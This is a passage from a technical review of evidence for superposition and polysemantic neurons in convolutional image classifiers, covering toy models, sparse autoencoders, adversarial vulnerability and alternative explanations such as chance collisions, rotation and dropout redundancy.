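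Another difficulty is that training may not reach the best solution. Elhage and colleagues often selected the lowest-loss network from many attempts, up to 1,000 in the table above, whereas people usually train a large classifier once. The theory explains why mixed neurons can lower the loss, but it does not predict that every mixed neuron arises for that reason. It cannot explain Bleher's quadrant classifier, which mixed two of its four neurons although it had enough to give each feature its own.

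Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably occur in real networks, as would the division into monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They were much less sure that real networks would show the same geometry, which they described as seeming "too elegant to be true", or the same behaviour during training, when features jumped abruptly from one fraction of a dimension to another.

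## Is there evidence of superposition in trained convolutional networks?

There is some evidence, but most of it is indirect. Researchers don't have a list of the features in a network trained on photographs, so they have to look for effects that superposition would have.

The last layer is an exception, because designers fix the number of outputs. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025) point out that ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories from only 512 numbers. Each category has its own direction in this 512-dimensional space, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal. If each category counts as a feature, this layer has more features than dimensions. But the network only has to give the right category the highest score, which is easier than recovering all 1,000 features. The argument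 also does not carry over to earlier layers.

### A car feature that loses its neuron

Olah and colleagues used the word "superposition" for a pattern they found in the middle of InceptionV1. In layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of the patch it covers and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal goes to a number of neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs, rather than to another dedicated car neuron.

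Mixed4c had already separated cars from dogs, and the next layer could have kept the car feature separate with a single neuron that copied the one in mixed4c. Olah and colleagues took the next layer's mixing of the two as a sign that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". If the network had never separated cars from dogs, its mixed neurons might only mean that the two were hard to separate.

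"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" suggests that mixing car and dog features in the same neurons saves neurons for more important tasks. A classifier that has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog needs many dog neurons, and it can also use them for cars as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. Suppose neuron A responds to dog heads facing left, neuron B responds to dog heads facing right, and both respond to cars. A later layer could then treat both neurons firing together as a car and only one firing as a dog.

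| Present at one position | A, B | Left head: ReLU(A − B) | Right head: ReLU(B − A) | Car: ReLU(A + B − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right-facing head | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and left-facing head | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 (should be 1) |

Two neurons carry three features here, and an error appears only in the last row. Some of the toy networks learned the same code.

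The car circuit shows that the network could have avoided mixing car and dog features, but not that mixing them helped the network. Olah and colleagues did not test whether widening the layer would produce a neuron for cars alone, or measure how accurately later layers recover the two features. The features might have mixed simply because nothing in training prevented it. The evidence is also limited to one circuit in one network, found by tracing connections by hand.

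### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to search a whole layer at once. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of learned directions,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ, which is never negative, is how active it is. Training minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), which favours descriptions that use little total activation. In the rotated code for curves and fur, for example, fur alone gives the vector (0.71, 0.71). Describing it with the two neuron axes takes a total activation of 1.41, whereas the fur direction takes only 1, so the penalty favours the fur direction.

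Gorton applied this method to five early layers of InceptionV1, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. In the first layer, the method learned twice as many directions as there are neurons. It learned four times as many in the next two layers and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. InceptionV1 divides these last two layers into branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton used only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

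The known curve neurons cover some orientations poorly. When Gorton showed the network artificial curves, some of the learned directions closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at the poorly covered orientations.

The autoencoders also split several mixed neurons. In conv2d1, a neuron that earlier researchers could not categorise split into detectors for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. In mixed3b, a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

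The most striking case is a neuron in mixed3b that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each curve and a third direction that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a flaw of the autoencoder and trained two more with a larger λ. In those, the maximum activation of the double-curve direction fell, while those of the single-curve directions rose.

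Gorton presents these as examples and does not try to show systematically that they are typical. They are good evidence that some features in InceptionV1 are spread across several neurons, but weaker evidence of superposition because, as Barez and colleagues note, such methods can recover clear features even without it. For example, an autoencoder could untangle the rotated code just as well. A dictionary eight times the size of the layer can also return more directions than the layer has neurons simply because it has room for them.

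A curve whose orientation lies between those of two of the new curve detectors may weakly activate both, so a direction that combines the two neurons would detect it. Whether the intermediate curve is an additional feature or another value of a single variable, orientation, depends on how a feature is defined.

Searching only one branch may also miss part of a feature. Gorton assumed that each feature would probably stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. In the later layer mixed4d, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that the 1×1 branch held a large portion of most colour features, but the 5×5 branch held only about 40 to 60 percent of each animal-part feature.

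### Directions that are clearer than neurons

Two other studies looked for clear directions by grouping similar activation vectors. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, examined Mixed_7b, a layer of 2,048 neurons near the end of InceptionV3. For each neuron they studied, they took the 100 images that activated it most and grouped them by the whole layer's activations. They removed outliers and groups of fewer than five images, then averaged the activation vectors in each remaining group to get a direction.

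The top images for neuron 35 showed apples and sports, and three of them showed net-like patterns. The method discarded the nets and produced separate directions for apples and sports. Neuron 16, which responds to elliptical shapes, gave only one direction. Most of the neurons analysed in this layer showed some polysemanticity.

Eight people, three of them experts, then looked at images that strongly activated the new directions. They always identified the intruder image, which came from another direction, and they agreed with suggested labels 97 percent of the time. The test was small, with only four intruder questions and six label questions.

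The number of directions the method finds also depends on how different two groups of images must be to count as separate. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, and the method either separated scuba divers from general underwater scenes or kept them together, depending on this setting. Nguyen and colleagues had faced the same problem with their turtle-and-diver neuron.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons with directions across a whole layer instead of choosing neurons to split. They used the 256 neurons in layer 1 of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They clustered the layer's activation vectors and took one direction from each cluster.

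Their score for a neuron or direction is the average visual similarity of the five images that activate it most, as measured by another network. They checked this similarity measure by using it to predict people's answers in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. For early layers, its predictions scored up to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The cluster directions scored higher than the neurons. The mean score for the cluster directions was −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder, in arbitrary units where higher is better. The cluster directions also scored higher than the neurons in a simulated version of the human experiment. The gap was largest when the similarity measure was colour and smallest when it was category.

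Klindt and colleagues found that cluster directions were clearer than individual neurons in trained networks. They consider this consistent with superposition, but two of their results weaken the case. Using 128 clusters worked as well as using 512, so the gain does not require more directions than neurons. Cluster directions were also clearer than neurons in untrained networks, so at least part of the gap does not come from training.

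Overlap between such directions does not establish superposition either. After ReLU, activations are never negative, so averages of activation vectors cannot point in opposite directions and nearly always overlap. Both studies therefore support the claim that single neurons are often the wrong unit to examine, which is also true of the rotated code, but they do not show that a layer holds more features than neurons.

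### Measuring superposition as compression

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure this excess directly. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up how active each of its features is over many inputs. Feature i's share of the total is pᵢ. From the shares they compute an effective number of features, F, and divide it by the number of neurons, N:

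H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

ψ = F/N

H is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when all the shares are equal. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, so ψ = 2 in a layer of two neurons. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F falls to 2.56 and ψ to 1.28. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and count any ψ above 1 as superposition.

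This definition is narrower than the usual one. If a two-dimensional layer holds four features with shares of 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, ψ is only 0.67. A layer could therefore have a ψ below 1 and still give overlapping directions to many rare features, the kind that the toy models predict will share neurons.

To check ψ, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, at many levels of sparsity. The ψ values from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the toy models' weights. The team also tested small transformers that sort or reverse short sequences, tasks in which features are probably not sparse. As one would hope from a measure of superposition, ψ rose to about 1 and no higher when they compressed these networks, and further compression damaged performance.

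However, F depends on the autoencoder. In one test, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but it kept growing with a weak penalty as the autoencoder split features into finer pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than relying on absolute values. Their results for convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, are changes relative to a baseline network, so they show how training affects F but not whether ψ in ResNet-18 is above 1.

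### Adversarial examples as a test

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network get it wrong. Superposition could explain why such small changes work. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary input activates few of them, so interference stays small. But an attacker who raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the readout of the target, without changing any single feature much.

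In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They described the evidence for a link as preliminary.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a more standard attack. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying how often features appeared from 100 percent of inputs to 10 percent. Vulnerability again increased with superposition, except for a marked dip where the models stored features in pairs with opposite directions. Making features rarer changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition, which complicates the comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should make the models look less vulnerable.

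They also tested the reverse effect with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs as well as clean ones. At a given sparsity, this reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared in detail, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. Many robust models were less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters as well as their number.

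There is no direct way to count features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. They expected more superposition to make activations harder to reconstruct. They took versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths, and trained autoencoders that could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. More robust networks had lower error at all three settings.

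Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for the lower error, but adversarial training might confine the activations to fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlapped. The paper's stated layer widths of 256 to 2,048 cannot be right for a standard ResNet-18, whose last layer has 512 channels.

Another experiment measured how many autoencoder features were active for clean and attacked images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack that alters the image in many small steps, but only to 128 under a simpler one-step attack. The first result fits the idea that attackers exploit many features at once. But an autoencoder trained on normal images might also use more features for any unusual input, and the experiment did not include random noise of the same size for comparison.

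Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition more directly, by passing a network's information through a narrow layer. In an artificial task, the network had to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the successful changes to the input closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions, and random directions score about 0).

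This mechanism could also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. When the inputs forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98 percent of successful attacks transferred. When features were uncorrelated and the arrangements varied, only 5 percent did.

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues mainly used vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. An attack that made a model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for ships and lowered the score for horses, as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each category. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so they must have had some other cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient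 for vulnerability but not necessary. In their runs with ResNet-50, overlap also increased as the layer narrowed.

The results of Bereska and colleagues fit least well with the idea that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. If it does, adversarial training should reduce the effective number of features. They tested this on small convolutional networks and ResNet-18. The number often rose with two categories, to as much as twice the baseline, but fell by up to 60 percent with ten. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in early layers but rose as much as fourfold in late ones. Making the network narrower removed the increase in late layers.

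Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those without it have to prune them. This might reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet has 100 times as many categories as CIFAR-10 and leaves networks less spare capacity. But the two studies also used different measures, and nobody has run both on the same networks. Bereska and colleagues also report results that their explanation does not cover. For example, in some networks mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it.

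The evidence from toy models is strong because researchers could change superposition and observe the effect on vulnerability to adversarial attacks. For ordinary convolutional classifiers, they have varied only adversarial training and measured superposition with proxies that give conflicting results.

### What convolution changes

The toy models have no images or filters, so applying them to convolutional networks requires additional assumptions, including one about sparsity. A feature can be common in photographs but rare at any one position. For example, if a layer has 14 × 14 = 196 positions and a feature appears at one position in half of all images, the feature is active in only 0.26 percent of activation vectors.

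In the two-feature toy model, sharing a dimension would then add only about 0.26 percent as much loss as dropping a feature, compared with 80 percent for features that are active half the time. Gorton observed that most positions in InceptionV1, such as those in backgrounds, produce small activations, which suggests that features are sparse in space.

But this protection is probably incomplete. A 5×5 filter in the next layer combines 25 positions, so a car at one position can interfere with a dog at another. Many classifiers also average over all positions just before the output, which combines features from the whole photograph. None of the experiments above varied how sparse features are in space, so the effect of spatial sparsity on superposition remains a conjecture. Both O'Mahony and colleagues and Klindt and colleagues averaged over positions before looking for directions, so they may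 have combined features that the network keeps at separate positions.

A convolutional layer shares its weights across positions, so a single arrangement of directions has to work everywhere in the image. The layer cannot use one code for the sky at the top and another for the road at the bottom. This is why both Gorton and Bereska et al. could treat each position as another sample of the same code.

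The shortage of neurons may be greatest in narrow 1×1 layers. In many branches of InceptionV1, a 1×1 convolution reduces the previous layer's channels to a small number before a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. If the narrow layer has 30 channels, it can represent at most 30 features in orthogonal directions, however many the previous layer had. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two convolutions' weights together when they drew their circuits, which leaves out the ReLU between them and hides the narrow layer. Gorton applied autoencoders to the outputs of the branches, not to the narrow layers inside them.

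In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing such layers. They studied blocks from small image classifiers. In these blocks, 1×1 convolutions expand and shrink the number of channels, and a "depthwise" convolution filters each channel separately. They considered it nearly impossible to observe superposition directly in such networks, so they tried to suppress it and measured how much accuracy fell.

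They did this with an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each activation by its softmax, a share that grows exponentially with the activation. It turns (4, 1, 1) into about (3.64, 0.05, 0.05), but (2, 2, 2) into (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). A signal concentrated in one neuron survives, whereas one spread over several shrinks. A normalisation step then rescales the result. The losses on CIFAR-10 depended on the type of block and on whether its own normalisation was batch normalisation or layer normalisation, which rescales the activations for each image separately:

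| Type of block | Accuracy lost with batch normalisation | Accuracy lost with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 and V3 | nearly 50% | 17% |
| MobileNeXt | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | 6% | about 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet blocks depend on interference and that ConvNeXt largely avoids it. They attribute the difference mainly to the depthwise convolution, which operates on the expanded channels in MobileNetV2 and V3 but on the original channels in ConvNeXt.

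The experiment shows that some designs tolerate SoLU much better than others, but the link to superposition is an interpretation. A new activation function can lower accuracy for other reasons, such as making the network harder to train. Also, the channels of the ordinary MobileNetV3 network overlapped little, and they overlapped more after training with SoLU, the opposite of what one would expect if SoLU had simply removed interference.

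## Can neurons mix features when there is room for each one?

They can, at least in small artificial networks. Bleher's trained classifier mixed coordinates in two of its four first-layer neurons, although four unmixed neurons would have been enough. Proposed explanations for mixing without a shortage of neurons include chance, rotation and protection against noise. It is harder to tell how much each contributes in a trained image classifier, because most would leave traces that look like superposition.

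### Features that meet by chance

Training starts from random weights, so one neuron may happen to respond slightly more than the others to two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte et al., 2023) showed that training can strengthen both responses until that neuron alone represents both features.

Their model resembles the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but has at least as many neurons (m) as features (n). It stores the features as h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … and reads feature i back as ReLU(Wᵢ·h), with no biases and no ReLU in the middle layer. Each training input contains a single feature at full strength. The loss includes a penalty on the absolute size of the activations, which favours using few neurons:

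L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

The first term is zero when feature i's direction has length 1. The second is the interference that remains after the output ReLU. In the third, ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of feature i's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

One ideal solution gives each feature its own neuron, with a weight of 1. Another puts two features on the same neuron, with weights of 1 and −1. Both solutions have the same loss because the output ReLU removes the negative interference. The starting weights therefore determine which solution training reaches.

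The penalty concentrates each feature on one neuron. If we ignore interference and a constant factor, a positive weight w changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ

The first part is larger for larger weights, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow, and those below it shrink. For example, with λ = 0.01 and a squared length of 0.9, the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the small weights disappear, the squared length gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, which eliminates larger weights too. Eventually only one weight remains, usually the one that started largest.

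Two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its place on the neuron. In the other half the signs are opposite and nothing separates the features. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of mixed neurons is

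n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons | Neurons per feature | Expected mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 4 |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range of widths and found that the number of mixed neurons followed the formula fairly closely. Widening the layer is therefore a poor way to prevent mixing, because collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, which is about 65,000 neurons for 256 features. Lecomte later added that every trained weight was either 0 or close to 1 or −1. This means the features lay along the neuron axes, so rotation can't explain the mixing.

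A reader commenting on the report questioned the training data, in which no two features ever appear together. If they sometimes did, a shared neuron would cause errors, and the reader expected mixing to fall sharply, perhaps to zero. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test different rates of co-occurrence. Their reply is partly convincing, because two unrelated features that are each active in 1 percent of inputs appear together in only one input in 10,000, so there is little pressure during training to separate them.

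A bigger obstacle to applying the result to image classifiers is that the model has no ReLU in its middle layer, which lets the mixed neuron have a positive activation for one feature and a negative one for the other. A neuron in InceptionV1 cannot output a negative number, and 4e:55 is positive for both cats and cars. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that later layers could use context to tell two such features apart, but they only outline a model of this. They also concede that penalties on activations are uncommon in practice. A later workshop paper from the same group, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental mixing.

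### Rotated and compositional codes

Chan's essay gives three other ways for neurons to look mixed without superposition. One is the rotated code, in which features don't overlap but aren't aligned with the neurons. Chan argues that when features are sparse, ReLU only weakly favours aligning them with neurons. Aligning two features helps mainly on inputs that contain both, and those are so rare that regularisation or random variation between training batches may matter more.

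An experiment on AlexNet fits this argument. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier and randomly rotated their output, which removed most of the neurons' clear meanings. They then retrained the later layers from scratch. The retrained network was almost as accurate, at 51.7 percent compared with 51.9 percent without the rotation.

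Rotation destroys the meanings of individual neurons, so ordinary training must favour the neuron axes to some degree. Partial rotation could still explain why some neurons mix features, particularly in networks with batch normalisation, which may make rotation easier.

A compositional code is a more extreme possibility. Three neurons that are each on or off can label eight dog breeds with the patterns 000 to 111. Each neuron is then active for four breeds that need not have anything in common. Mathematical proofs about how much a network can memorise often use similar constructions, which pack data into the binary digits of the weights. Chan doubts that training would produce those constructions, since they need extremely large or precise weights, but thinks something like a dense binary code is conceivable in a network that has to memorise a lot of unstructured data.

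Whether such a code counts as superposition depends on what we call a feature. If each breed is a feature, three neurons hold eight recoverable features, which is superposition. A later neuron can detect the breed 101, for example, by computing ReLU(A − B + C − 1), which is 1 for that pattern and 0 for the other seven. If the three digits are the features, every neuron is monosemantic, although a person looking at the images would not recognise what each one stands for.

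### Regions instead of directions

Chan's remaining case is a representation that is not linear. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for cats and 2 for cars. Both features lie along the same axis, so no choice of directions separates them, but a later layer can use the size of the activation, a:

- cat: ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(a − 2)
- car: ReLU(a − 1)

At a = 1 these give 1 and 0, and at a = 2 they give 0 and 1. Chan expects networks to use some codes of this kind, but thinks linear features may explain the great majority of their behaviour, because simple linear methods for reading and changing activations work so well.

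In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) developed this possibility into a different account of what carries a single meaning. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the layers together compute one fixed set of weighted sums plus constants. The points in activation space that give the same on-off pattern form a flat-sided region called a polytope. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in just one neuron, so the network treats the points in them similarly. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes, and that a direction is polysemantic when it overlaps with several such groups.

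Multiplying all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same positive number can change the predicted class, even though it doesn't change the direction of the activation vector. Direction alone therefore cannot determine what the later layers do. For example, suppose the score for "cougar" is h and the score for "cheetah" is 3·ReLU(h − 1), where h is an activation. Tripling h from 1 to 3 changes the scores from 1 and 0 to 3 and 6, so the prediction changes from cougar to cheetah.

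The first of three predictions that Black and colleagues tested was that small regions of activation space have a single meaning. They grouped activation vectors from one branch of layer 4c in InceptionV1 by similarity, and most groups were monosemantic. Some contained images of one type of animal. However, they also used a standard method for splitting activations into non-negative parts, and found directions in InceptionV1 that appeared to have a single meaning throughout. The monosemantic groups are also only weak evidence against the view that directions carry meaning because, as Black and colleagues point out, a network that changes smoothly must treat sufficiently similar activations in similar ways.

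They also predicted more ReLU boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure this, they counted the neurons that were on for one image and off for the other, then divided by the distance between the two activation vectors. This boundary density was slightly but significantly higher for images of different classes, and the gap grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show this difference. But superposition leads to the same prediction, because a network needs ReLU boundaries to suppress the interference between overlapping features.

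Their last prediction was that scaling an activation vector would change the predicted class where it crossed many boundaries. This was only partly right. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation vector and zero, but many class changes occurred when the vector was scaled up into areas with few boundaries.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether regions were worth the extra complexity, and had no way to break a network into regions that could be understood independently. Their results support the modest claim that the size of an activation matters as well as its direction. They used a version of InceptionV1 with batch normalisation, which the original lacks, so its neurons may mix features to a different degree than those Olah and colleagues studied.

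### Spreading features to survive noise

Spare neurons can also protect features from being lost. Dropout, a common training technique, sets a random fraction of neurons to zero at each step. A feature that depends on one neuron disappears whenever that neuron does, so training with dropout tends to favor spreading the feature over several neurons. Bereska and Gavves list this redundancy as an alternative explanation for polysemantic neurons.

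Redundancy doesn't have to mix features, since a network could give each feature two neurons of its own. But mixing can provide the same protection with fewer neurons. Take two features, a and b, that are either 0 or 1, and three neurons that carry a, b and a + 2b:

| Features present | All neurons working | Neuron 1 lost | Neuron 2 lost | Neuron 3 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
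| b | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| a and b | 1, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 0 |

No pattern occurs in more than one row, so a later layer could still work out which features were present if any one neuron were lost. Giving each feature two neurons of its own would take four neurons instead of three. The third neuron is polysemantic even though the layer has more neurons than features.

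Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated how much capacity redundancy can preserve under dropout. If dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, the capacity of a code without redundancy falls from C to about C(1 − D)ᴺ, while a code that repairs the damage at every layer can keep about C(1 − D). With D = 0.2 and ten layers, the first code keeps about 11 percent of its capacity and the second can keep about 80 percent.

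The same framework applies to superposition. Without noise, the best code for sparse features uses about p dimensions per feature, where p is the probability that the feature is active. Marshall and Kirchner found that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues roughly followed this rule, except where the networks used more robust but less compact codes. Networks should therefore pack features tightly when there is no noise and spread them out when there is, but neurons can mix features in either case.

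To look for redundancy in practice, Marshall and Kirchner trained a ResNet-18 autoencoder on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout. They used principal component analysis to measure how much of a layer's variance lies along each of its main directions. The variance of the k-th direction fell roughly as a power of k, and a steeper fall means the layer uses fewer of its possible activation patterns. More dropout generally made the fall steeper. In the later layers, the variances also began to form a step, as expected from an error-correcting code.

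This is reasonable evidence that dropout makes a layer's code more redundant. It does not show that dropout makes neurons mix features, because rotating the axes leaves these variances unchanged. The same measurements could come from a layer in which each feature has several dedicated neurons.

In one experiment that did look at individual neurons, Zhou, Bau and colleagues removed dropout from AlexNet's fully connected layers and found more texture detectors but fewer object detectors in its last convolutional layer. If dropout were a major cause of mixing, one might expect clearer neurons of both kinds without it. But the test was indirect, because the dropout was in later layers than the neurons they examined.

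### Telling the causes apart

The mechanisms lead to different expectations about a trained layer:

| Cause | Effect of widening the layer | More recoverable features than neurons? | Overlapping directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Mixing falls as neurons catch up with features | Yes | Yes |
| Chance collisions | Mixed neurons fall in proportion to 1/m | Not needed | Yes, for the pairs that collide |
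| Rotation | Little change | No | No |
| Protection against noise | Mixing may continue | Not needed | Possible |

Zhou, Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors after tripling the width of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, and again when they widened earlier layers. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original. Superposition would explain the extra detectors, but so would chance collisions becoming rarer in a wider layer. There were no further gains beyond 768 neurons, possibly because the layer already had enough neurons for every useful concept, or because something other than width limited it. The experiment counted the concepts that had a detector, not the neurons that mixed features, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

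A wider network may also learn more features, which would hide any benefit from easing the shortage of neurons. This could be one reason Zimmermann and colleagues found that neurons were no clearer in wider classifiers. To separate superposition from chance, researchers would need to plot the number of mixed neurons against width while keeping the number of features fixed. Lecomte and colleagues did this in their toy model, but nobody has done it for a convolutional network trained on photographs.

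Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, added neurons without adding weights. They split each neuron into several smaller ones, divided its incoming weights among them, and pruned small weights to keep the total number of weights constant. Their main test was a logical formula that is true if at least one of eight clauses is true, where each clause requires four inputs to be 1. An ordinary network with eight neurons was 78.7 percent accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 88.7 percent when the weights were divided at random, and to 99.4 percent when inputs from the same clause were kept together.

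Kong and colleagues take this as support for superposition, and the gains were generally larger when there were more clauses per neuron. The improvement in accuracy also suggests that the collisions were not the harmless kind Lecomte and colleagues describe, since separating those should not improve accuracy. But in the example with eight clauses, the network in principle had enough neurons, since one ReLU neuron can check one clause. The original network still had clear codes for only four of the clauses. Training had apparently missed an available solution, much as it did in Bleher's classifier.

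Adding neurons also improved accuracy when Kong and colleagues trained a classifier together with a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. However, they split neurons in the classifier, not in the convolutional layers. Extra neurons also let a network compute more complicated functions, so the improvement does not prove that the neurons mixed features less.

Lecomte and colleagues suggest a more local intervention, though they did not report trying it. One would copy a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. If the mixing was accidental, each copy might come to represent one feature. But the extra neuron would also relieve a shortage of neurons, so a successful split would not show whether the mixing was accidental or caused by a shortage. Keeping the width fixed and looking for a less mixed solution with the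 same loss is more informative. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found such solutions in toy models.

If a neuron mixes cats and cars by accident, it should mix different things when the network is retrained from another seed, meaning other random starting weights. But superposition can also produce different mixtures, so a change doesn't show that the mixing was accidental. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy networks with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons, starting each member of a pair from a different seed. They compared how the neurons combined the features that both networks represented. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Features had to share neurons because there were too few for each to have its own, but the seed influenced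 which features shared a neuron.

Longon and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to separate the features. In the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, the separated features matched much better across seeds than the neurons did. With eight neurons they matched less well, possibly because the two networks represented few of the same features. Separating the features also improved the match between the deeper layers of networks trained on ImageNet. This suggests that networks from different seeds represent many of the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons. Superposition, chance and rotation could each cause this.

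Zhou, Bau and colleagues also trained three copies of AlexNet from new random seeds and found similar numbers of concept detectors in each, but they did not report whether the same concepts shared a neuron in every copy. A mixture that recurred across seeds would be evidence against chance alone, but it could still come from superposition or be a single feature that nobody has recognised.

**Counting recoverable features** is the most direct test of superposition. Shi and colleagues argue that recovering more features than a layer has neurons would show that the layer holds that many, whereas a list of neuron labels would not. The researcher has to choose a type of decoder and an acceptable error in advance, then show that a single decoder recovers every feature to that standard. Nobody has done this convincingly for a hidden convolutional layer. Researchers could try it with labelled concepts,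 since the Broden images have 1,197 of them and AlexNet's fifth layer has only 256 neurons. But many concepts occur together, so a decoder might predict "bedroom" from a bed without the layer representing the two separately.

Testing whether feature directions overlap can rule out a pure rotation, but little else. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, two features that share a neuron point in exactly opposite directions, even though the layer has room for both at right angles. Directions estimated from average activations after a ReLU also nearly always overlap, whatever causes the mixing.

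As Shi and colleagues note, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Computer-drawn images would make this easier than photographs, since an experimenter could control which shapes and textures appear and how often they appear together. The experimenter could then train convolutional networks on the same images with different widths, seeds and amounts of dropout, and measure how the number of polysemantic neurons depends on each.

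## Can training be made to produce single-feature neurons?

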